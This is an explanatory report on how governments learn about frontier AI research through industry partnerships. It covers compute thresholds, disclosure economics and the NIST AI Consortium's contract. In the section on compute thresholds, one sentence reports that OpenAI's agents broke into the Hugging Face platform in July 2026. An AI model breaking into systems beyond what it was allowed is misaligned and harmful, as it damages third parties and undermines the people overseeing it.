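# Public-private partnerships in AI safety: how governments use industry consortia to follow AI research

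## What governments want to know about AI research, and why companies hold it

In a public-private partnership in AI safety, a government body works with private organisations to find out what AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how to prevent it. These partnerships range from contracts between one company and one agency to groups with hundreds of members. Governments use them to agree on ways of measuring AI, prepare technical standards and test particular models. They also want to learn where AI research is heading early enough to prepare. Officials have few other ways to find out, because most advanced AI research happens inside a few companies, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

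### Some terms

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable at the time, so it can fall well behind the frontier within a year. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as science problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

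An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, under conditions the tester sets. In red-teaming, testers look for failures by acting as attackers and trying to get the system to do something it should not. Both are part of the official work of the main US partnership. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) is the notice inviting organisations to join, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. Its list of tasks includes benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm and methods for successful red-teaming.

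Research direction means what AI developers are working on and what it is likely to make possible, before they release or publish it. It does not include the abilities of released products, which anyone with a subscription can test, or business plans such as a price rise or a new office. For example, a company's researchers might have found a way to train a model that can work for a month without supervision, and expect to have it running by spring. Customers and shareholders might not know about this. Research direction sometimes overlaps with business plans, as when an order for a new data centre limits the experiments the company can run two years later.

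### Why published research is not enough

Officials can see where most sciences are going by reading journals, attending conferences and looking at who is winning grants. For frontier AI, these sources give a partial and late picture, in large part because the research is so expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $10 million on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours. Public agencies and universities do not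 have the money to repeat the companies' experiments.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected from OpenAI's GPT-4 that rising training costs might concentrate frontier research in this way, leaving it to an oligopoly. It also projected that better algorithms and hardware would cut the cost of reaching any given level of capability roughly a thousandfold in five years. If so, a great many people will soon be able to do what only a handful of companies can do today. A government that waits for the public version will eventually get the information, but with little time left to act on it.

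AI companies publish some detailed research, but they choose what to release and when, and they have tended to hold back the figures that reveal most about progress. One such figure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits, and commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in kind on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that "Labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic had written more bluntly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot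 see what is going on inside AI companies.

### Five signals of research direction

Five kinds of information reveal the most about where AI research is going: computing and spending plans, research agendas and staffing, unpublished training methods, the abilities of unreleased models, and how much of the research AI does. Outsiders can see a good deal of the computing and spending plans but almost nothing of the last two.

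Computing is the easiest to follow because it depends on physical goods that somebody has to make, ship and install. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate by Venkat Somala and Josh You of shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with the manufacturer Broadcom. They estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Such counts don't show how the chips are used. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions, train the next model or run hundreds of small experiments, and the split between these uses is more informative about research than the total. Anthropic has accordingly made the allocation of its computing power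 one of three measurements it offers to the public.

Outsiders can learn about a company's research agenda and staffing from job advertisements, the papers it allows its staff to publish, and news about where departing staff go. These sources show roughly which subjects the company cares about, but not how many people are on each project or which approaches it has tried and dropped. A government would learn a lot from knowing that three companies had all given up on the same idea. Companies have also volunteered less about their agendas and staffing than about other topics. Anthropic's three measurements cover computing, the oversight of AI agents and the share of research that AI performs, but not what its researchers are working on.

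Unpublished training methods matter because they can change what a model can do without any visible change in what went into it. Kaplan's data, summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), give a clear example. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The pattern is stronger in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for the difference. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not run all the capability tests in the same configuration, but these problems are unlikely to explain why the model with the worse pretraining result scored twelve points higher.

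Outsiders see the results of such methods once a product is on sale, but have to guess how they were achieved. The size of the training run does not help much. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, probably took less than 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4o. A combined total would have obscured the reasoning training, even though that was what set o1 apart. Even published figures can be hard to interpret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from OpenAI's curve that the company's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of capability showed no comparable jump, and researchers do not agree on why.

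Outsiders normally know nothing about unreleased models until launch day, but the December disclosure was an exception. Anthropic's chart ends with three points marked as internal models, from August, September and November 2026, none of which the company had released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, pointed out that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Anthropic model on the market. OpenAI's curve also included an unreleased model from November. The strongest models were therefore some way ahead of those on the market, and at least one of Anthropic's had existed for over three months without the public knowing. However, a government can learn from a single score on a company's own index only that a stronger model exists, not whether it is better at writing software, at breaking into it or at biology,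 and each would call for a different response.

The share of research done by AI affects how quickly everything else a government knows about AI research goes out of date. If AI systems design experiments, write the code and fix the errors, progress can speed up without new data centres or staff, and an observer who counts chips and job advertisements will miss it. A government then has only the companies' own accounts, unless someone independent can inspect their records. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures, and says it plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

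### What outsiders got wrong about Anthropic's training runs

Lawmakers have relied heavily on one measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and models above a threshold, commonly 10²⁶ FLOP, face duties that smaller ones do not. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives several reasons for using this measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Because it tracks cost, it also spares small firms. The paper notes, however, that the measure is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with little compute could be dangerous.

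Companies rarely publish how much computation their models used, so analysts estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic stated that estimates for its own models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made the point on social media on the day of Kaplan's post.

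The reaction on the discussion forum LessWrong shows how outsiders make such estimates and how fragile the estimates are. backslashN (2026) started the thread, in *backslashN's Shortform*, by calling the news very bad for proposed international agreements that depend on checking who has large amounts of computing power. Vladimir Nesov, who had published his own estimates, reviewed them in reply. He had supposed that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or some 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. He based this on what Anthropic could plausibly earn on each answer it sold, and on guesses about the number format used in training, the chips' efficiency and the amount of training text relative to the model's size. After the statement, he changed several of these guesses together. He halved the number of chips to about 25,000 and cut the model's active size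 from 650 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 450 billion. No public information had allowed him to choose between the two sets of guesses beforehand.

Nesov also read the wording closely, as a government should. Anthropic's statement corrected the outsiders' picture but left it incomplete. It referred only to "most" of the models the company had released that year and gave no figure for any single one, so the training runs for its strongest models could have been much larger.

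A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss strong models on its own, according to McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on it had already left one serious incident outside the rules, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, and McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'. He could not be sure, because Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures either. Companies keep them secret for competitive reasons, and he acknowledged that publishing would have some downside for Anthropic.

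Lawmakers had therefore set a threshold based partly on a quantity they could not observe, and they learned how it related to real models when a company chose to disclose it publicly. A smaller disclosure about frontier training had come earlier, as a correction to an article. Willison (2025) reproduced a note from the article's writer, whom Anthropic had contacted after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

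### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Outsiders had no figure for Anthropic, and for Google DeepMind they had two company statements, made about six weeks apart, that suggest different conclusions.

In October 2026 Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on the first of its Gemini 4 models. In the part on the risk from AI that carries out machine-learning research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved.

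On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He also credited it for the pace of launches. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people, and he said that humans would keep overseeing it.

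The accounts may well be compatible. End-to-end acceleration means that the whole process from an idea to a finished model takes less time. AI could do most of the debugging without speeding up that process if the slow part is waiting for a training run to finish or deciding what to try next, though its help might still make the finished model better. The accounts also cover different periods, since the October finding could cover only the work up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was looking back on three further releases. Or only the emphasis may have changed, because companies use safety reports to show that risks are under control and interviews about a run of successful launches to sound ahead of their competitors.

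Nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right. Doing so would require a measurement that Google made the same way in both months, such as how long a standard research project takes with and without AI help. A government that wants this figure has to ask Google for it, and the answer will depend partly on what kind of arrangement the two have.

### Six kinds of arrangement

Companies and officials work together through several kinds of arrangement, and people often use their names loosely. A research consortium is a standing group of organisations that agree to do research or share information under common terms. In NIST's consortium, each member signs a cooperative research contract with the agency. A consortium can have hundreds of members who never see one another's models. A testing agreement is a contract between one company and a government body that gives the government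 access to the company's models for evaluation, as in the US agreements of May 2026. Such an agreement may give government staff access to an unreleased model.

A trade association represents the shared interests of companies in an industry, usually to lawmakers and the public, and answers to the companies that pay for it. An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts, often including people from industry, whom a government appoints to advise it. Its members have no duty to hand over their employers' data. A standards body writes technical specifications that companies can adopt, such as a common procedure for testing a system. NIST's consortium contributes to this work by preparing early texts, which it calls zero drafts, for standards bodies led by the private sector. An information-sharing centre passes warnings among organisations that face the same threats, as banks do with news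 of cyberattacks. Because it deals mainly with incidents and weaknesses, it is more useful for learning about recent failures than about what researchers will build next.

### The US bodies and their names

Two American bodies, NIST's consortium and the government's testing centre, come up often in this subject, and both have changed their names. The centre, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, has had three names. CAISI, the abbreviation of the name it took in 2025, is a convenient label for it in any period.

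- **2 November 2023.** NIST publishes its invitation to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), whose purpose is to support the new US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre's original name.
- **8 February 2024.** The consortium has more than 200 members, after more than 600 organisations sent letters of interest. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* later gives the membership as more than 280.
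- **June 2025.** The Commerce Department renames the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is where the abbreviation CAISI comes from.
- **29 May 2026.** NIST announces that AISIC is now the NIST AI Consortium, with a wider remit that includes promoting the adoption of AI, and calls for new members.
- **Autumn 2026.** The testing centre becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press was using the new name by 8 November.

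## Information asymmetry: when a company's word can be believed

Google knows how much AI speeds up its own research, but a government can only find out by asking. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. It would do little harm if both wanted the same decision, because the company would pass on what it knew. It becomes a problem when the company would gain if the government believed something slightly untrue.

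Economists treat the problem in two ways, depending on whether the listener can check what he is told. In one approach, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, the informed party can keep quiet but cannot lie. In the other, it can say anything. AI companies make both checkable and uncheckable statements, often in the same document. A safety report may give a test score that an outside evaluator could reproduce, followed by the staff's judgement that the score is no cause for concern.

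### Statements that nobody can check

Suppose an official asks a company how much its next model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. After months of working with the model, the company's staff have a good idea of the answer, which the official lacks. A disaster would hurt the company too, so it does not want to mislead the government completely. But it pays for many of the precautions, so whatever the actual risk, it would like the government's estimate to be slightly too low.

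If the official believed exact risk figures, the company would understate each one slightly. If the official expected this and added the same amount back, the company would understate them further, so the official cannot believe exact figures. Vague reports can be credible because they leave no room for a small lie. A company that can say only "low" or "high" has to choose between two very different estimates. When the risk is severe, saying "low" would make the government's estimate lower than even the company wants, so the company does better to tell the truth.

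Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, the informed party in all such communication in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

In *Lecture 4*, slides from an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple case in which the sender wants a higher estimate. Here we reverse it to fit a company that wants a lower one. The risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The government picks an estimate, and its loss is the square of its error. The company's loss is the squared distance between that estimate and a target 0.05 below the true risk, where 0.05 is the company's bias.

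When the government hears that the risk lies in a certain interval, its best estimate is the midpoint. Now take a company whose risk is exactly at the cutoff *t* between two intervals. It must be indifferent between the two reports, or companies just to one side of the cutoff would switch. With squared losses, this means that its target, *t* − 0.05, lies halfway between the two estimates. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one length *U*, the estimates are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *U*/2, and the halfway point is *t* + (*U* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* − 0.05 gives

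*L* − *U* = 0.2.

Each interval must therefore be longer than the one above it by 0.2, which is four times the bias. The lengths must also add up to 1, the length of the scale. If the top interval has length *x*, three intervals have a total length of 3*x* + 0.6, which equals 1 when *x* is about 0.13. Four intervals have a total length of 4*x* + 1.2, which equals 1 only if *x* is negative, which is impossible. So the company can make at most three distinct reports that the government has reason to believe.

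| Report | True risk | Government's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

Reassuring reports are the least precise. An official who hears "low" can rule out slightly less than the upper half of the risk scale, while "high" narrows the risk to a fairly small range, because a company inclined to understate risk has no reason to exaggerate it.

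The larger the company's bias, the less it can credibly report. A bias of 0.01 allows only seven distinct reports. At 0.10 there are only two, and "low" covers the bottom 70% of the scale. At 0.25 the company can convey nothing, because dividing the scale into even two reports would require the lower interval to be longer than the upper by 1, the length of the entire scale. These are upper limits. If the official ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the official is then right to ignore them.

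The company also loses by this. With three reports, the government's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it knew nothing. The company's average loss is that error plus the square of its bias, or about 0.018. If it could commit to telling the exact truth, its loss would be only 0.0025. In this model, a company should therefore welcome a cheap way for others to check its statements, even if it cares only about its own interests. Anthropic's plan to place outside evaluators inside the company makes sense for this reason alone.

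The model fits AI companies best where they report forecasts and judgements, such as what staff expect the next training run to produce. Its assumption of a fixed bias is less realistic, because a company wants regulators to think its models are safe and investors to think they are powerful, and the same fact often bears on both. The model also describes a single conversation, whereas a company that deals with an agency for years has a reputation to protect. Nobody has measured an AI company's bias on a scale from 0 to 1, so the cutoffs are only illustrations. The more reliable lesson is that reassurance deserves less weight the more a company stands to gain from giving it.

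### Better questions

An official can get more out of cheap talk by asking about facts that can take only a few widely spaced values. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the truth can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. A company with a bias of up to ⅛ would then report it honestly, because even the smallest lie would move the estimate further than the company wants. "Has the model finished training?" is a better question in this respect than "How worried are you?"

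Comparisons can also be credible when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about a seller who has two goods and wants to make a sale, but does not care which good the buyer takes. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. In the worked example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. Similarly, an AI company that wants little scrutiny but does not mind where it falls could credibly tell officials to worry more about its model's hacking abilities than its biology abilities. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, since even a slight preference between the answers could determine what the seller says.

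Officials can also ask two companies the same question. If the answers differ, the government can act on an assumption that both companies would dislike, for example that the risk is extreme. Each company then does best by telling the truth, as long as it expects the other to do the same. This works only if both companies know the answer. They may both know whether a certain training method keeps working at larger scale, but neither knows what the other's unreleased model can do. The companies could also agree on a false answer beforehand.

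### Evidence that anyone can check

When listeners can check a statement, they can also learn from silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may be vague but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty.

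The same reasoning applies to AI companies that differ in safety. Suppose their safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is now the best, and each has a test result that proves its exact position. If all kept silent, the government would assume the average, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The companies still silent would then average 0.25, and those above 0.25 would publish too. The average would fall to 0.125, then lower still, until only the worst company had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

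If this reasoning worked perfectly, a government would need a law against lying but no law requiring disclosure. Grossman showed that it does not depend on competition, because a monopolist's customers can reason the same way. But he assumed that explaining and checking a claim costs practically nothing. He contrasts a doctor's class standing, which a patient can check, with the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. To judge a doctor's contribution to ulcer research, the patient might need four years of medical school.

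"Our model is safe" is as vague as the doctor's boast. A score on a named test is more like a count of apples, but testers who make little effort to draw out dangerous behaviour will get a reassuring score. An official would need to know a lot about testing to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic published their training-loss curves within two weeks of each other in late 2026, which looked a little like the start of unravelling, but readers had to take both curves on trust.

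### Silence with an excuse

Grossman also assumed that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Without this assumption, the seller's silence is ambiguous. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He attributed this to investors being unsure whether the managers have such information. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the same idea. Outsiders cannot tell ignorance from bad news, so some firms disclose and others do not.

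AI companies can often say truthfully that they don't know whether a model can do something dangerous, because nobody has yet tried the right test.

To see how much the excuse is worth, suppose again that safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only half of the companies have evidence of their own position. Having evidence or not is a matter of luck, unrelated to safety. Companies with evidence publish it if their safety is above some cutoff *c*. Two groups then stay silent:

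- The companies without evidence are half of the total, and their average safety is 0.5.
- The companies with evidence below the cutoff are a share 0.5*c* of the total, and their average safety is *c*/2.

The average safety of all the silent companies is therefore

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*c* × *c*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*c*) = (1 + *c*²) ÷ (2 + 2*c*).

A company exactly at the cutoff must do equally well whether it publishes, which gives it an estimate of *c*, or stays silent, which gives it this average. Setting the two equal gives *c*² + 2*c* − 1 = 0, so *c* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Companies with evidence stay silent below that point and publish above it.

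In this example, 71% of companies say nothing, and about three in ten of these are hiding bad results. The government gives every silent company an estimate of 0.41. That is too high for the companies hiding bad results, which average 0.21, and too low for the ones that don't know their results, which average 0.5.

A silent company's excuse that it has no evidence becomes less believable as more companies have evidence. If 90% of companies have evidence, the cutoff falls to 0.24, and at 99% it falls to 0.09. A government can therefore learn more by ensuring that companies run tests, even if it never requires them to publish the results, because fewer silent companies can then plausibly claim to have no evidence.

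A company has more reason to test if it can keep bad results secret. In the model, a company that tests in private and publishes only good news gets an average estimate of 0.59, against 0.41 for one that never tests. If a court or regulator can later force the company to disclose its results, this advantage disappears and the company may prefer not to test. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how US regulators get information from industry, note that a firm can benefit from ignorance when knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes. Strong powers to obtain test results could therefore lead companies to test less, unless the law also requires testing.

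Companies may also stay silent because the details of a test can help competitors or show attackers where a model is weak. Suppose again that every company has evidence, but that publishing it harms a company as much as losing 0.1 on the safety scale. A company at the cutoff *c* gets *c* − 0.1 by publishing and *c*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *c* is 0.2, so the worst fifth of companies stay silent. In this case, though, the government at least knows that a silent company has a poor result.

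Firms still make these calculations when the law requires disclosure. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models firms that weigh the costs and benefits of obeying a disclosure rule, including the penalty if they are caught breaking it. Franke and Simons (2023) studied rules that apply only to bad news and that the authorities enforce only some of the time. In their model, the worst firms disclose because the rule requires it, the best disclose voluntarily, and those in the middle say nothing. A law that makes AI developers report only serious incidents would probably also leave those in the middle silent.

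### When silence suits the whole industry

In the models of disclosure, a company publishes good news because it improves the government's opinion of the company. When the government can also regulate the company, good news can hurt it too. As Coglianese and colleagues explain, the more regulators know about what firms can technically do, the more easily they can design and justify stricter rules. The firm usually cannot take the information back, and the rules that follow also apply to its competitors. An AI company that shows it can monitor its agents cheaply has also shown that the government could reasonably require everyone to do so.

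Firms in an industry may therefore all prefer that nobody talks. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with a game between two firms, A and B. Each pair of numbers below is A's payoff followed by B's.

| | Both silent | Only A reveals | Only B reveals | Both reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the same interests | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 6, 6 |
| B gains by revealing alone | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 11 | 4, 6 |

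In the first version, neither firm wants to reveal anything as long as the other stays silent, so both keep the 10 that silence brings. In the second, B does better by revealing, whether A stays silent (11 instead of 10) or reveals (6 instead of 0). A can predict this, so it reveals as well and gets 4 instead of 0. Both firms end up worse off than if they had stayed silent, and the regulator gets the information. This happens because B's payoff for revealing while A stays silent rises from 8 to 11, a small change that a regulator may be able to bring about with a reward. A firm that merely suspects its rival of having B's payoffs may also decide to reveal first.

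In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays were jointly opposing a ban on CFCs, the propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. The S.C. Johnson Wax Company then announced that it would stop using them, and the government learned from this that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants two decades earlier, and few of its aerosols contained CFCs, so a ban would hurt its competitors more.

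An official should therefore ask what a company would gain by disagreeing with the rest of its industry. If the lower computing threshold that Anthropic recommends would burden it more than most of its competitors, the company is arguing against its own immediate interest, which makes the recommendation more believable. But an official cannot confirm this without seeing the competitors' figures.

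Firms that talk to regulators also risk punishment from the rest of the industry. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after his firm cooperated with regulators, trade association leaders attacked it and competitors sometimes tried to delay its construction projects. Employees who talk can lose their jobs and struggle to find another in the same industry. Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, the source of any information would be hard to hide.

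### What a regulator can do

Coglianese and colleagues recommend that regulators look for the firms or employees who lose least from talking, or change the incentives with rewards and penalties. They rate six tactics by how much each contributes to these two strategies. The ratings are the three scholars' judgement, based on cases and interviews, and the evidence comes mostly from industries such as chemicals and tobacco.

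| Tactic | Example | Finding willing sources | Changing incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making approval depend on disclosure | Applications to sell new drugs | Medium | Low |
| Compulsory reporting and access | Orders to mutual funds to hand over trading records | Low | High |
| Rewards and recognition | Amnesty for firms that submit overdue studies | Low | High |
| Voluntary requests | Surveys of safety equipment | High | Low |
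| Formal meetings | Public hearings and advisory committees | Medium | Low |
| Informal contact | A phone call to a trade association | High | High |

When disclosure is compulsory, firms cannot simply decline, but the regulator has to know what to ask for, and firms seldom volunteer more than the question requires. It is also hard to prove that an answer is incomplete. US law required chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for failing to report. Yet when the agency offered an amnesty, companies handed over 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. Some said the rules had been unclear, which may be true, but the agency had still been making decisions without the studies.

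The Food and Drug Administration's investigation of tobacco in the 1990s shows how several tactics can work together. The agency's laboratory first tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, but learned nothing useful. Investigators then promised confidentiality to current and former employees, one of whom confirmed that the industry had the technology to make tobacco without nicotine. They found more evidence in patent applications, where the companies had told another part of the government that they could control nicotine levels. The head of Philip Morris also agreed to show officials around a cigarette factory, which nobody on the team working on the rule had been inside before. The regulation still failed, because the Supreme Court later ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco products.

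Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to seek information from willing sources before compelling anyone to provide it, unless the matter is urgent, because an adversarial relationship is hard to repair. They also advise comparing what different sources say and building long relationships in which a firm that deceives the agency will face consequences later. In AI, an agency could compare a company's account of an unreleased model with the agency's own tests, the company's chip orders and former employees' reports.

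Coglianese and colleagues' preference for informal contact is more controversial. A private phone call protects the source and allows follow-up questions, but it makes favours easier to hide. They concede that useful exchanges may look just like corruption or regulatory capture from the outside.

### What governments, rivals and the public do not know

Governments also know things that companies do not. An intelligence agency may have learned that a foreign service is trying to steal a company's models, while the company has noticed only a few odd logins. Governments also keep the details of nuclear weapons secret, so a company may need official help to check whether its model's answers about them are accurate. The company then has to decide how far to trust the government. An agency that wants companies to spend more on security has a reason to exaggerate the threat, and it can withhold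 its evidence to protect its sources. The cheap-talk model then applies with the roles reversed, so a warning of serious danger is less informative than it sounds.

Officials also know what rules they are planning, and companies badly want to find out. According to Coglianese and colleagues, regulators can trade this knowledge for information from companies. One corporate vice president described his Washington staff as almost "joined at the hip" with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, supplying them with data and learning what they were thinking. Laws that make agencies publish their plans and release documents on request serve the public, but they leave officials with less to offer in exchange.

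AI companies also know little about one another. Each knows which of its own experiments failed, but not whether its competitors have tried the same thing. An agency that talks to several companies in confidence could notice a pattern that none of them can see, such as a safety problem that each believes only it has. The agency could not easily warn them without revealing what it had heard. Helping competitors understand one another better is also not always in the government's interest. In the silence game, a firm may talk because it fears that its rival will, so regular meetings that reassured companies about each other's intentions could make it easier for all of them to keep quiet.

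The public usually knows least, and an agreement between a company and an agency may not help it much. In 1992 a US appeals court held that agencies could withhold virtually any business information that firms had given them voluntarily, partly so that firms would keep cooperating. If an agency has access to a company's models and says nothing about them, the public, much like the investors in Dye's model, cannot tell whether the agency found no problem, did not look for one, or found something it had agreed not to publish. Coglianese and colleagues suggest keeping some contacts between regulators and industry confidential for three to five years and then releasing the records. In AI, the models discussed in those records would have been replaced long before the release.

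## How the NIST AI Consortium works

The NIST AI Consortium brings AI companies, universities, charities and officials together under one contract. How much the government can learn from it depends first on what the contract requires members to share and lets them withhold.

The contract is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the usual US form for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. NIST drew up the consortium's version in 2023. Every member signs it unless legally barred from doing so, in which case NIST can offer a separate agreement. NIST amended the contract in 2026 but has said little publicly about the changes, apart from the consortium's new purpose and what members may say about their membership.

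### What members pay and contribute

Under the 2023 contract, each member pays $1,000 a year and must make an intellectual contribution to the research. The fee is too small to matter much to either side. If all 290 members at the consortium's peak had paid it, NIST would have collected $290,000 a year, about 3% of CAISI's budget.

The main requirement of membership is an intellectual contribution, which each organisation proposes for itself. In a letter of interest, it states the role it wants to play, the expertise it will bring and the data or products it will use. NIST now expects contributions ranging from AI models and datasets to knowledge of psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities) and rooms for workshops. An AI company can therefore offer something that reveals little about its research, such as advice on how to document a dataset.

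The contract also bars NIST from paying members, so each covers its own staff costs. A large company can send people to every meeting, while a small research group has to choose which ones to attend. Members also have little reason to spend time on questions that matter only to the government. For example, a company is more likely to help write a testing standard that its customers may ask for than to help officials forecast its next model.

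NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, state that a company's contract with NIST must name everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly. If the company wants to bring in another researcher who knows more about a subject, that person has to wait until NIST has returned a signed amendment.

### Control, secrets and publication

The contract provides for working groups and steering committees but leaves final authority with NIST. The agency can therefore start work on a question that companies would rather avoid, but it cannot order them to share what they know, because the consortium relies on their agreement rather than on legal powers.

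The contract restricts the sharing of proprietary information, such as trade secrets and unpublished designs. Companies also have their own reason to be cautious, because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold trade secrets, but the agency and the courts make that decision, not the company, so companies protect their secrets best by not giving them to NIST. NIST asks applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest and warns that it will not treat anything in them as proprietary.

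The consortium publishes its results collectively, after a 30-day review. Collective publication protects a company that reports an awkward problem, since readers cannot tell which company reported it. It also prevents readers from comparing companies. For example, an official who reads that some developers have trouble monitoring their AI agents will not know whether the report refers to one small firm or three of the largest.

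Clause 4.6 leaves national-security testing of specific models to separate agreements. Testing whether OpenAI's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would fall under one of those agreements. NIST (2026) made much the same distinction in March, in slides for its advisory committee. According to the slides, CAISI gets access to models before and after release through its memoranda of understanding, including those with frontier companies. It gets access to private benchmarks and to proprietary data on how AI is spreading through CRADAs, including the consortium's. Even the proprietary data concern the use of AI rather than research into it.

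### Following one finding through the rules

Suppose a member company is training a model with a new method. Its researchers notice that the unreleased model can guide someone through a difficult laboratory procedure, although its score on a widely used biology test is unremarkable. The test measures factual knowledge, while the model has become good at detecting when a procedure is going wrong and correcting it.

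The company first has to decide whether to mention the discovery. It may have joined the consortium to work on something else, and the researchers who made the discovery may not be named in its contract. If it does mention it, its lawyers will probably remove the training method, which is a trade secret. They will also want to cut any description of the model, because Google, OpenAI, Meta and other competitors belong to the same consortium. The biology working group then hears only a general warning that the test does not measure the ability to correct mistakes.

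That warning is still useful. University researchers in the group can look for the same problem in models already on sale, and NIST can use its final authority to make a better test a priority. An alert official might also guess that the company noticed the problem because it has a model with this ability. To find out, the official would have to ask the company privately or have CAISI test the model, if the company has agreed to such tests.

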